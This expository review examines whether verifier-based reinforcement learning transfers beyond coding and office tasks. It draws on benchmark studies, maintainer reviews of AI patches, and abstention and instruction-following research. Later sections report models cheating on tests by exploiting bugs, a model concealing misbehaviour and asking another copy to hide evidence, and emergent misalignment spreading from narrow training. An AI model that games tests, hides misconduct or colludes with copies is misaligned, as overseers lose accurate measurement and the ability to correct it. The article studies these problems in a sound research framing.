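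The agent's scores rose on two benchmarks that used a harness it had not used in training. A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools, gives it instructions and controls when it acts. SWE-Marathon also allows up to ten hours for a task, much longer than anything in the training set, and Terminal-Bench 3 includes work in science, hardware and media as well as software. These results show that gains from coding practice can carry over to a new harness, longer tasks and, to some extent, new subjects.

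All of these tests still require the agent to produce something at the command line for a program to check. The researchers measured nothing else, so the run can't show whether the agent got better or worse at office work. The closest evidence among the results above is the comparison of training in five areas, where coding practice produced only 6% of the gain on a tool-use benchmark that training directly on tool use did. That coding practice may teach an agent less about using tools than fixing real software projects does.

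The most encouraging evidence for wider transfer comes from how the agent failed before training. On DeepSWE, half of its failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 stated requirements, the agent built nearly everything but attached two functions to the wrong part of the program, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed all 137. On other tasks, it began to write tests based on the request instead of its own solution and, before editing, to list what it mustn't break. The median number of steps it took on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

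The same thoroughness would help a person preparing a legal memo. But the training tasks spelled out each requirement and rewarded the agent for meeting it. A request for a market-entry plan seldom lists everything that would make the plan good, so an agent that has become better at meeting stated requirements may still not know what the unstated ones are.

### From office work to code

Another Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), tested transfer in the other direction more directly. It trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web pages and files. None of the tasks involved software engineering, and a typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 turns.

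| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks held back from training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The two coding gains are smaller than the gain on the held-back office tasks but still notable for an agent that had practised no software engineering. Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation for SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, puts the gain between about 1.5 and 10 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. The Terminal-Bench result is much weaker evidence because version 2.1 of that benchmark has only 89 tasks, so a gain of 2.8 points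 would be two or three more successes.

The gain of 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the 4.7 points that Kimi K2.7 Code gained from coding practice, is weak evidence that training on office work improves coding more than training on coding does, because the models were so different. Kimi already solved 60.1% of the problems, and the rest were presumably harder.

The office training also included a stage before reinforcement learning. Because the original model rarely completed the tasks, the researchers first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. It may have picked up Kimi's general way of working from those examples, and some of that could be useful for code. Mehta and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. The results are therefore evidence about the two stages combined, and only indirect evidence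 about learning from automatic scores.

Some of the tools were also familiar. The office collection included tasks with terminals and the command-line language bash, which coding agents use constantly, and it shared some tools with Toolathlon. Moving from spreadsheets to software is easier when the agent can keep using commands it has already learned.

The reward might also have raised scores on other benchmarks just by teaching the agent not to give up early. A program scored each attempt by checking the final files and other results, but attempts that met fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making several tool calls, finishing normally and using more than three different tools. Persistence might partly explain why the score on the office part of an earlier Toolathlon evaluation rose from zero to 16.5. It is a less likely explanation for the gains in finance and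 shopping, where scores started at 25.0 and 50.0.

Scores on two parts of BFCL-V4, one of them a test of hallucination, fell slightly. A second and third pass of reinforcement learning over the 363 tasks didn't help, and performance eventually declined. The researchers suspect overfitting and think more varied tasks would be more useful than more repetition.

### What carried over from a spreadsheet

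In one Toolathlon task, the agent had to calculate yearly growth from a workbook. When the original model opened the workbook, some cells showed the text of formulas instead of numbers. It treated those cells as missing data and discarded values that the report needed. After training, the model saw the same formulas but reopened the workbook in a way that showed their stored results.

Much of what the trained model needed there was specific to the task, such as the workbook's location, the command to open it, and the setting that returns stored results instead of formulas. None of that would help in a software project or even with a different spreadsheet program. But checking the cells' contents, recognising that something had gone wrong and trying another way to read them would be useful almost anywhere.

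The same study describes a similar difference on a coding task, which included a requirement about valid names in a project called Ansible. The original model wrote its own check, which crashed because the model misused an imported function. The model then changed the test setup. The trained model found and used the project's existing central check for such names. The location of that check was another local fact that the model had to look up, but its habit of finding out what was already there more likely came from earlier practice.

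Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, examine the same training run in more detail, so their paper isn't independent support. They group the portable habits into choosing the right immediate goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, holding on to the original requirements, and verifying the result. Their example is a review of a company's software subscriptions. If an agent notices that automated accounts generate most of a program's activity but then compares only human logins, a heavily used program will look idle, and the agent may recommend cancelling it. A coding agent makes much the same mistake when it reads a requirement but forgets it by the time it finishes.

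These cases are examples of habits that carry over, but they can't show how common such habits are, because the researchers looked mainly at tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model passed. Another language model proposed the explanations, and the researchers then checked them against the records.

Their counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid that selection. The share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the agent reread less information. The average number of lines it added fell from about 416 to 112, which suggests more focused changes. The agent's habit of testing carried over to software, which it had not practiced in this training, but the share of problems it solved rose by only 5.8 points. To write a useful test, an agent must also know what the program should do, and to repair the program, it must know how to fix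 it.

### Practice in a simulated shop

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), also at Surge AI, trained a customer support agent in an environment the company built. The environment simulates Corecraft, a fictional retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools for jobs such as looking up orders and processing returns. They trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks and tested it on another 150, where its pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

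The workshop abstract for the same work (Mehta, 2026, *Corecraft*) compares this with 33.49% for Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. One pass through 1,000 tasks was enough to put GLM 4.6 ahead in this shop. Anyone who saw only that comparison could easily mistake the effect of practice there for greater general ability.

Mehta and colleagues report that their agent also improved on tests outside the shop it was trained in, with gains of 4.5% on making several function calls at once, 7.4% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, and 6.8% on Toolathlon. The retail test resembles the training because it also involves serving a shop's customers. Toolathlon covers 32 applications and is a better test of adapting to new tools. The researchers credit the realism and variety of their training environment, but they didn't train a second agent in a simpler one for comparison. Liu and colleagues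 also found that realism was a poor predictor of transfer.

Corecraft also shows how a strong model can fail by missing a small detail of an interface. GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's November orders, using a search tool that returned at most ten results. It set the limit itself, received exactly ten orders going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. The habit of checking whether a list is complete can carry over to new tools, but here the agent also needed to notice that the number of results matched the limit. Unfamiliar tools may signal problems in ways that an agent hasn't learned to recognise.

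Corecraft's reward comes closer to grading unverifiable work than the other studies' rewards do. A language model judged each final response against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. Most of the criteria still concern facts, such as whether the response identifies a power supply that is too weak for a graphics card. The benchmarks outside the shop, like the coding and office benchmarks in the other studies, are scored automatically. Gains on them can show that an agent handles new tools better, but not whether a customer would find its explanations clearer or a manager would trust its advice.

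## What passing the tests leaves out, even in coding

Tests don't verify everything that matters in software work. A patch (a proposed change to a project's code) should also be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. Training on tests involves the same subject, tools and length of task as writing a patch with these qualities, so only the kind of reward differs. If that training doesn't improve these qualities, there is less reason to expect it to help with a legal memo.

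Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who work at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, describe a typical case in *Introducing FrontierCode*. One task was to add a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the rest straight to the error stream. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will end up there.

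### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project merges into its main code. These four work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 issues. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers not to penalise missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

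METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The 31 weren't a random sample, but they give little sign that the tests were rejecting good patches.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so a score of 100% would mean that maintainers accepted the agent's patches as often as the human ones.

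Before this correction, the agents' merge rate averaged 34.9 points below their test score. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6% of issues and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 22.7%. The correction divides 22.7% by 0.68, which raises the merge rate to 33.4%, still little more than half the test score.

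The weak point in this calculation is the baseline, which comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches that their own projects had merged years ago, which would make the baseline too high and exaggerate the gap. But the baseline would have to be about 39% for the gap to disappear, and there was a gap in all three projects.

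METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which an agent fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. Both figures are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

### Why they said no

The maintainers gave three reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor (too wordy, for instance, or contrary to the project's standards). The first two are failures of behaviour, which more thorough tests could catch, so only part of the 24-point gap concerns work that no program can score.

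Code quality varied between models with nearly the same test results. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches in the sample, GPT-5 had 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. An agent's ability to pass tests is therefore a poor guide to whether its code is otherwise acceptable.

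METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, lists the faults in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had averaged per task.

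All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had faulty documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. Four patches are far too few to give reliable percentages, and METR calls the repair times very rough.

Even so, a program could find some of the faults on the list. Developers already use programs called linters to catch formatting errors. Lu and colleagues check an agent's tests by running them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. Training could reward an agent for passing both checks using existing methods. Judging documentation and readability, however, requires a reader or a rubric that stands in for one.

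Maintainers also differ in taste. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, says that good style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". The 68% baseline suggests he is partly right. But METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there, and on this looser standard the agents' scores were still roughly half of what the tests indicated, so disagreements over the last few details can't explain most of the gap.

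### Whether the gap is growing

METR also reports that the merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR treats these results as weak evidence that the merge rate is rising more slowly.

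Even a solid difference of 9.6 points wouldn't mean that quality was falling behind. If maintainers always accepted 58% of passing patches, METR's corrected average, a 10-point rise in the test score would raise the merge rate by 5.8 points. The gap would widen by 4.2 points even though the typical passing patch was no worse. In METR's sample of 95 issues, the number of passing patches rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, in about 15 months. That is roughly 28 points a year, enough to widen the gap by about 12 points a year at a constant acceptance rate. The measured trend is therefore compatible with passing patches that stayed equally good or improved slightly.

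### Building on an agent's code

If an agent's code is poor in ways the tests miss, the next change to it should be harder to make, and researchers can measure that difficulty without asking anyone's opinion.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had an agent write them again. They kept only rewrites that passed all the existing tests. The same agent then tried to resolve a real issue in the project twice, once starting from its own rewrite and once from the human original. It did worse with its own code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

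Changes in how the rewritten code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which attempts would fail, but the usual measures of complexity and length didn't. For example, an original function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. When a rewrite contained such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. But a judge model could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to one of these changes, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

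Three of the four models were from 2025. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, and reached a different conclusion. The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agents attempted each later change both on top of the developers' earlier patches and on top of their own earlier work. Their solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

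In 68% of those cases, however, the agent's own earlier code was already failing hidden tests from earlier tasks. When that code passed all of those tests and hadn't already solved the next task, 57.0% of attempts starting from it succeeded without breaking earlier work, compared with 54.3% of attempts starting from the developers' code. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 6.1 points. If the tests missed any problems in the agent's earlier code, those problems didn't measurably lower the next agent's success rate.

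The size of the jobs may explain part of the disagreement. The median project in Pan and colleagues' study has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines. Small repairs offer few chances to organise code badly. In Patel and colleagues' study, the average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes but 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where structure matters most. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), which was designed to test structure directly, is consistent with this. It used hidden checks on code organisation and classed 64 of 483 results as correct in behaviour but wrong in structure.

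In both studies of later changes, an agent made the changes. An agent can reread a whole project in minutes, even a cluttered one, so code that is easy for an agent to build on might still take a human an afternoon to review.

### Newer models and merged code

Both the models and the benchmark in METR's study are out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason, meaning that the problems appeared in models' training data. Contamination probably inflated scores, but it doesn't obviously create a gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, since a model that remembers the human fix should do well on both. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench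 Pro, the suggested replacement, are broken.

Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode benchmark covers models from 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and decided which faults would block a merge in their own projects. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Other patches earn points for each item they meet on a list that includes style and readability, and a language model grades some of the items. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

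Scores have since risen. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the same-sized set in October. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one comes from a revised version that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says gives zero to any run that looks up the solution online. A patch without blocking faults can still lose points for style, so the score can be lower than the share of mergeable patches, and at least 54.6% of Opus 5.5's patches must have had no blocking faults.

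FrontierCode gives a zero for wrong behaviour as well as for bad design, so a low score can't show how many working patches a maintainer would reject, which is what METR measured. Cognition also sells coding agents and deliberately picked hard tasks. The benchmark does show that the strongest models of 2026 still often fell short of what maintainers wanted, and that they were improving quickly.

The evidence from code that real projects have accepted is more mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and reports that, on several measures of quality and later upkeep, the agents differ more from each other than from human developers, so a single verdict on "agent code" may not mean much. Maintainers can catch problems that tests miss, but they can also approve code with problems that measurement would reveal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged patches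 in which agents had tried to make software faster, and finds that nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

Researchers have also tracked how long agents' code lasts before somebody rewrites it. But according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the results depend on how survival is measured, and earlier studies tracked different units of code, including single lines, files and whole patches. Long survival is also ambiguous, because developers leave code alone both when it works well and when nobody uses it.

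### Failed transfer or missing instructions

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Its agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas human developers usually revise their patches before a project accepts them. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If so, the agents had the skill and lacked only the instructions. METR raised another possibility in its 2025 study, that training against automatic scores makes models better mainly at work that can be scored automatically.

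An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one model the same issues three times, first with the bare description, then with the project's written standards, and finally with a round of comments from a maintainer. If the written standards bring the merge rate near that of human patches, the model was missing instructions. If the model breaks rules it was just given, or fixes only the faults the maintainer points out, missing instructions weren't the main problem.

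FrontierCode supplies part of the second condition, because its prompts include each project's rules for tests, formatting and style. Opus 4.8 still missed much of what the maintainers wanted. This suggests that a page of rules would not be enough, but it is not conclusive, because the prompts are designed to make the agent infer some of the maintainer's intentions, and Lu and colleagues report no runs without the rules for comparison.

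Even a clear result from this experiment wouldn't show what training on tests had contributed. To find that out, maintainers would have to review patches from the same model before and after such training, with the same full instructions each time, and we would compare the share of passing patches they accept. Suppose that before training, 40 of 100 patches pass and maintainers accept 20 of them, and that after training, 60 pass and they accept 30. The number of accepted patches has risen by half, but maintainers still reject half of the patches that pass, so the training has made more patches pass without making the passing ones any better.

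The comparison should use issues the model can solve both before and after training, since the newly solved ones may be harder to solve neatly. Training a third copy directly on maintainers' decisions would make it possible to express the gain from training on tests as a share of the gain from direct training.

None of the patch-quality studies described here makes that before-and-after comparison. The closest evidence comes from Surge AI, which trained an agent on office work and found that it also made smaller changes to software and tested them more often afterward. Maintainers tend to like small, tested patches, but no maintainers were shown the agent's changes.

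## What gets worse outside the training tasks

Training models to pass tests may not make their patches more readable, and it can make other behaviour worse. The released models that Hu and colleagues compared lost about three points on average outside the subjects they were trained on, but that average doesn't show which behaviours got worse. Researchers have looked more closely at whether models answer "I don't know" when they should, follow instructions, and do a task as intended when a shortcut would also pass.

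### Why a guess always pays

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right gets an average reward of p by guessing, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, even if it is one in a thousand.

GRPO can make a model more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times, admits once that it doesn't know, and guesses the other seven times, once correctly. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.65, while each wrong guess and the admission of ignorance get −0.38. The seven guesses average about +0.05, so training makes guessing slightly more likely and admitting ignorance less likely. This effect comes from hard problems that the model sometimes gets right, because a group of attempts that all fail provides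 no training signal. If the model then guesses at questions that have no answer, that habit has also transferred from training.

Suppose the scoring rule instead gave 1 point for a correct answer, subtracted c points for a wrong one, and gave zero for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct would earn p − c(1 − p) points on average, so guessing would score higher on average than "I don't know" only when p is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. The verifier could apply this rule with the answer key it already has.

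Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of the ordinary rule. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems that all had answers. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems. One problem gave the average of a list of consecutive integers after one number had been removed, but didn't say where the list began. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

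On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or below. The 30% was already a poor score, so training removed most of a weak skill. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as a refusal, so a response that explained what was missing without that phrase would have counted as an answer.

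### Larger models and everyday questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, many of them outside math. In one question, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight.

Their best-known figure is a 24% average drop in abstention among reasoning models. It comes from only two models, each compared with the version it was trained from, and both had learned to reason by imitating worked examples. The figure therefore doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning, although imitation could pass on habits that the imitated model had learned through reinforcement learning.

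The Tülu 3 models are better evidence, because their developer released a version after each stage of training. For most kinds of unanswerable question, abstention improved while the models learned from examples and then from human preferences. It got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on math and on instructions that a program can check. For questions that lacked a necessary detail, however, abstention dropped sharply earlier, when the models learned from examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples contained few such questions.

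The models often seem to detect when a question can't be answered. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Letting one model reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or worse. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described when not to answer increased abstention without causing many needless refusals. This suggests that training mostly changed how the models respond when they are uncertain. However, Kirichenko and colleagues think a prompt is unlikely to fix a deeper weakness in how models reason about uncertainty.

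All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may have reduced the problem since. There is little evidence from 2026. After Surge AI trained an agent on office work, the agent's score on a hallucination test fell slightly, which fits the pattern but could easily be chance.

### Adding questions that have no answer

Shi and colleagues also tried a simple remedy: they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model 1 point for refusing those and 0 for answering them. The table shows percentage scores after ordinary training and after training that included the unanswerable problems.

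| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems (refused) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
| Unanswerable factual questions (refused) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
| GSM8K, school math (correct) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
| MATH-500 (correct) | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 43 → 40 | 70 → 70 |
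| AMC 2023, competition math (correct) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to refuse unanswerable problems, but their scores fell by 3 to 8 points on the AMC competition problems and by up to 5 points on other math tests. The smallest model needed a training mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

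The gain on factual questions may come from refusing too readily rather than from a skill transferred from math. Shi and colleagues tested the models on unanswerable factual questions and answerable math problems, but never on answerable factual questions. A model that refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many answerable ones. In addition, another model, o3-mini, wrote the unanswerable problems used in training, and two of the researchers judged only about 87% of a sample valid. On roughly one in eight of these problems, the model may therefore have been rewarded for refusing when it shouldn't.

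### Instructions that nobody scored

Math problems seldom include instructions beyond how to format the answer, and the verifier checks only the answer. This training therefore doesn't reward a model for keeping to a word limit or writing in the language the user asked for. It does reward long reasoning when that leads to correct answers, which can make it harder for the model to follow a request to be brief.

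*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) describes a controlled test in which researchers trained several Qwen2.5 models on math problems, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. Both methods improved reasoning but neither improved instruction following, and the paper concludes that the training weakens a model's ability to follow users' instructions. Reinforcement learning did better in Huan and colleagues' experiment, where it left the IFEval score almost unchanged while imitation lowered it by about 27 points. The choice of benchmark may matter, because IFEval consists of everyday requests, whereas the benchmark in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* attaches its instructions to math problems, where the habits from training are strongest.

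*When Thinking Fails* (2025) compares 15 models and finds that reasoning before an answer can by itself make them worse at simple requirements, such as mentioning a word three times. One remedy it proposes is a separate classifier that decides when the model should reason. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, and every open model it covers did so in fewer than 25% of cases. This matters less to most users, who care about the answer, than to anyone who wants to control or inspect how a model reasons. Neither paper isolates the effect of training with a verifier.

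Average scores can also miss part of the damage. Users need answers that are both correct and in the form they requested, and *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) examines whether verifier training preserves both together. Suppose a model is correct in 60% of its answers, follows instructions in 70%, and does both in 55%. If training raises accuracy to 80% and leaves instruction-following at 70%, the share of answers that do both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The model could therefore have become less useful even though neither score fell.

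A program can easily check many instructions, such as word counts, required phrases and formats. In the five-area comparison in *To Mix or To Merge*, direct training on such instructions worked far better than math training did. Developers can therefore limit this harm by scoring whether a model follows instructions as well as whether its answers are correct. For instructions that a program can't check, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports training Command R7B with checklists that one language model wrote and another applied. Instruction following improved substantially. Math scores also rose, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and 3.7 to 4.3 on AIME 2024, although the training included no math. The AIME gain is little more than one problem out of 30, but it suggests that a model can learn to follow instructions without getting worse at math.

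### When the check itself is wrong

Training can lead to guessing and neglected instructions even when the verifier judges every answer correctly. A faulty verifier adds a different problem. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward needn't be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task.

A program that compares answers may reject a correct one because the model wrote it in an unexpected form, and training then discourages sound reasoning or teaches the model a layout. Accepting bad work is a more dangerous error. For example, if an agent makes eight attempts at a coding task, two might pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests, while only one of the six honest attempts passes. The verifier scores all three passing attempts the same, so each gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each failure gets −0.77. Cheating attempts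 therefore average +1.29 and honest ones −0.43. Training on this task shifts the model from honest work toward cheating, and the effect is strongest on hard tasks, where honest attempts usually fail.

Cheating on training tests matters most if it changes how the model behaves elsewhere, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues give a controlled example of bad behaviour spreading from narrow training in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study from June 2026. They trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its scores on two health evaluations fell by 30 and 35 points, as intended, but its scores on three evaluations unrelated to health also fell, by 27, 36 and 46 points. One of those three measures how well the model complies with OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour.

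The researchers deliberately taught this model bad advice, rather than rewarding it for exploiting a weakness it had found in a test. In their summary, Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained to write insecure code, or to cheat in realistic scenarios, began to behave badly in unrelated settings. The medical experiment makes that spread more plausible, but it can't show how much ordinary training against imperfect tests contributes to it. A model that cheats once in a thousand attempts may learn something quite different from one that cheats in nearly all of them.

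### Eleven hours or 270

This had practical consequences for METR when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

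METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested on the same harness. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
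|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The longest tasks in the test take a person about a day, so the figure of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond them. Leaving out the attempts in which the agent cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The usual rule of counting those attempts as failures could understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

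The same difficulty affects evidence of transfer. An agent that learned to cheat in training could also cheat on a quite different benchmark, and its higher score would look like better skill unless somebody read its attempts.

METR's result doesn't prove that training on checkable tasks caused the cheating. OpenAI doesn't publish what it trained the model on, and METR says prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

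METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the incidents and reported them. It credits OpenAI partly for not training against the model's written reasoning, since a model punished for reasoning openly about cheating may learn to hide its intentions. METR would become more worried if a future model showed much less misconduct, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

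### What a perfect verifier would fix

Cheating results from faulty checks, while guessing and neglected instructions result from what the developer chose to score. If a verifier never made mistakes, training would no longer reinforce cheating. It would still reward guessing as much as before, because a lucky guess is a correct answer, and it would not reward following instructions unless the verifier also checked for that. None of these harms is inevitable when a program does the scoring. Developers can score refusals to answer and word limits automatically, and they can repair tests when they find weaknesses, although they are unlikely to find every weakness in tests for large software tasks.

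Much of what people want from an adviser can't be fixed this way, because no program can reliably tell whether the adviser has been candid about weak evidence in a report or has thought enough about what could go wrong with a plan. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether a small amount of training on such conduct would change a model's behaviour widely.

### A small dose of good conduct

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One used OpenAI's standard mixture for reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with invented conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, in 12 fields from law to creative writing. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier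 is real, and the criteria reward the model for withdrawing the claim and for not inventing a new citation.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers hadn't used in training, which cover deception, cheating on tests, safety, and health advice. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

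Some of the gains were in areas far from the training topics. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A third model, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations. Training on good medical advice seems able to improve a model's general conduct, much as training on bad medical advice can damage it.

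The gains depended on rewarding the traits. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the trait rewards, but none did when the researchers kept the 5% of conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The model's other skills did not get worse. It scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 23.4% for the standard model, and its science score was 4.7 points higher. The coding gain is surprising because the model had less ordinary training. The published error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so the coding result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

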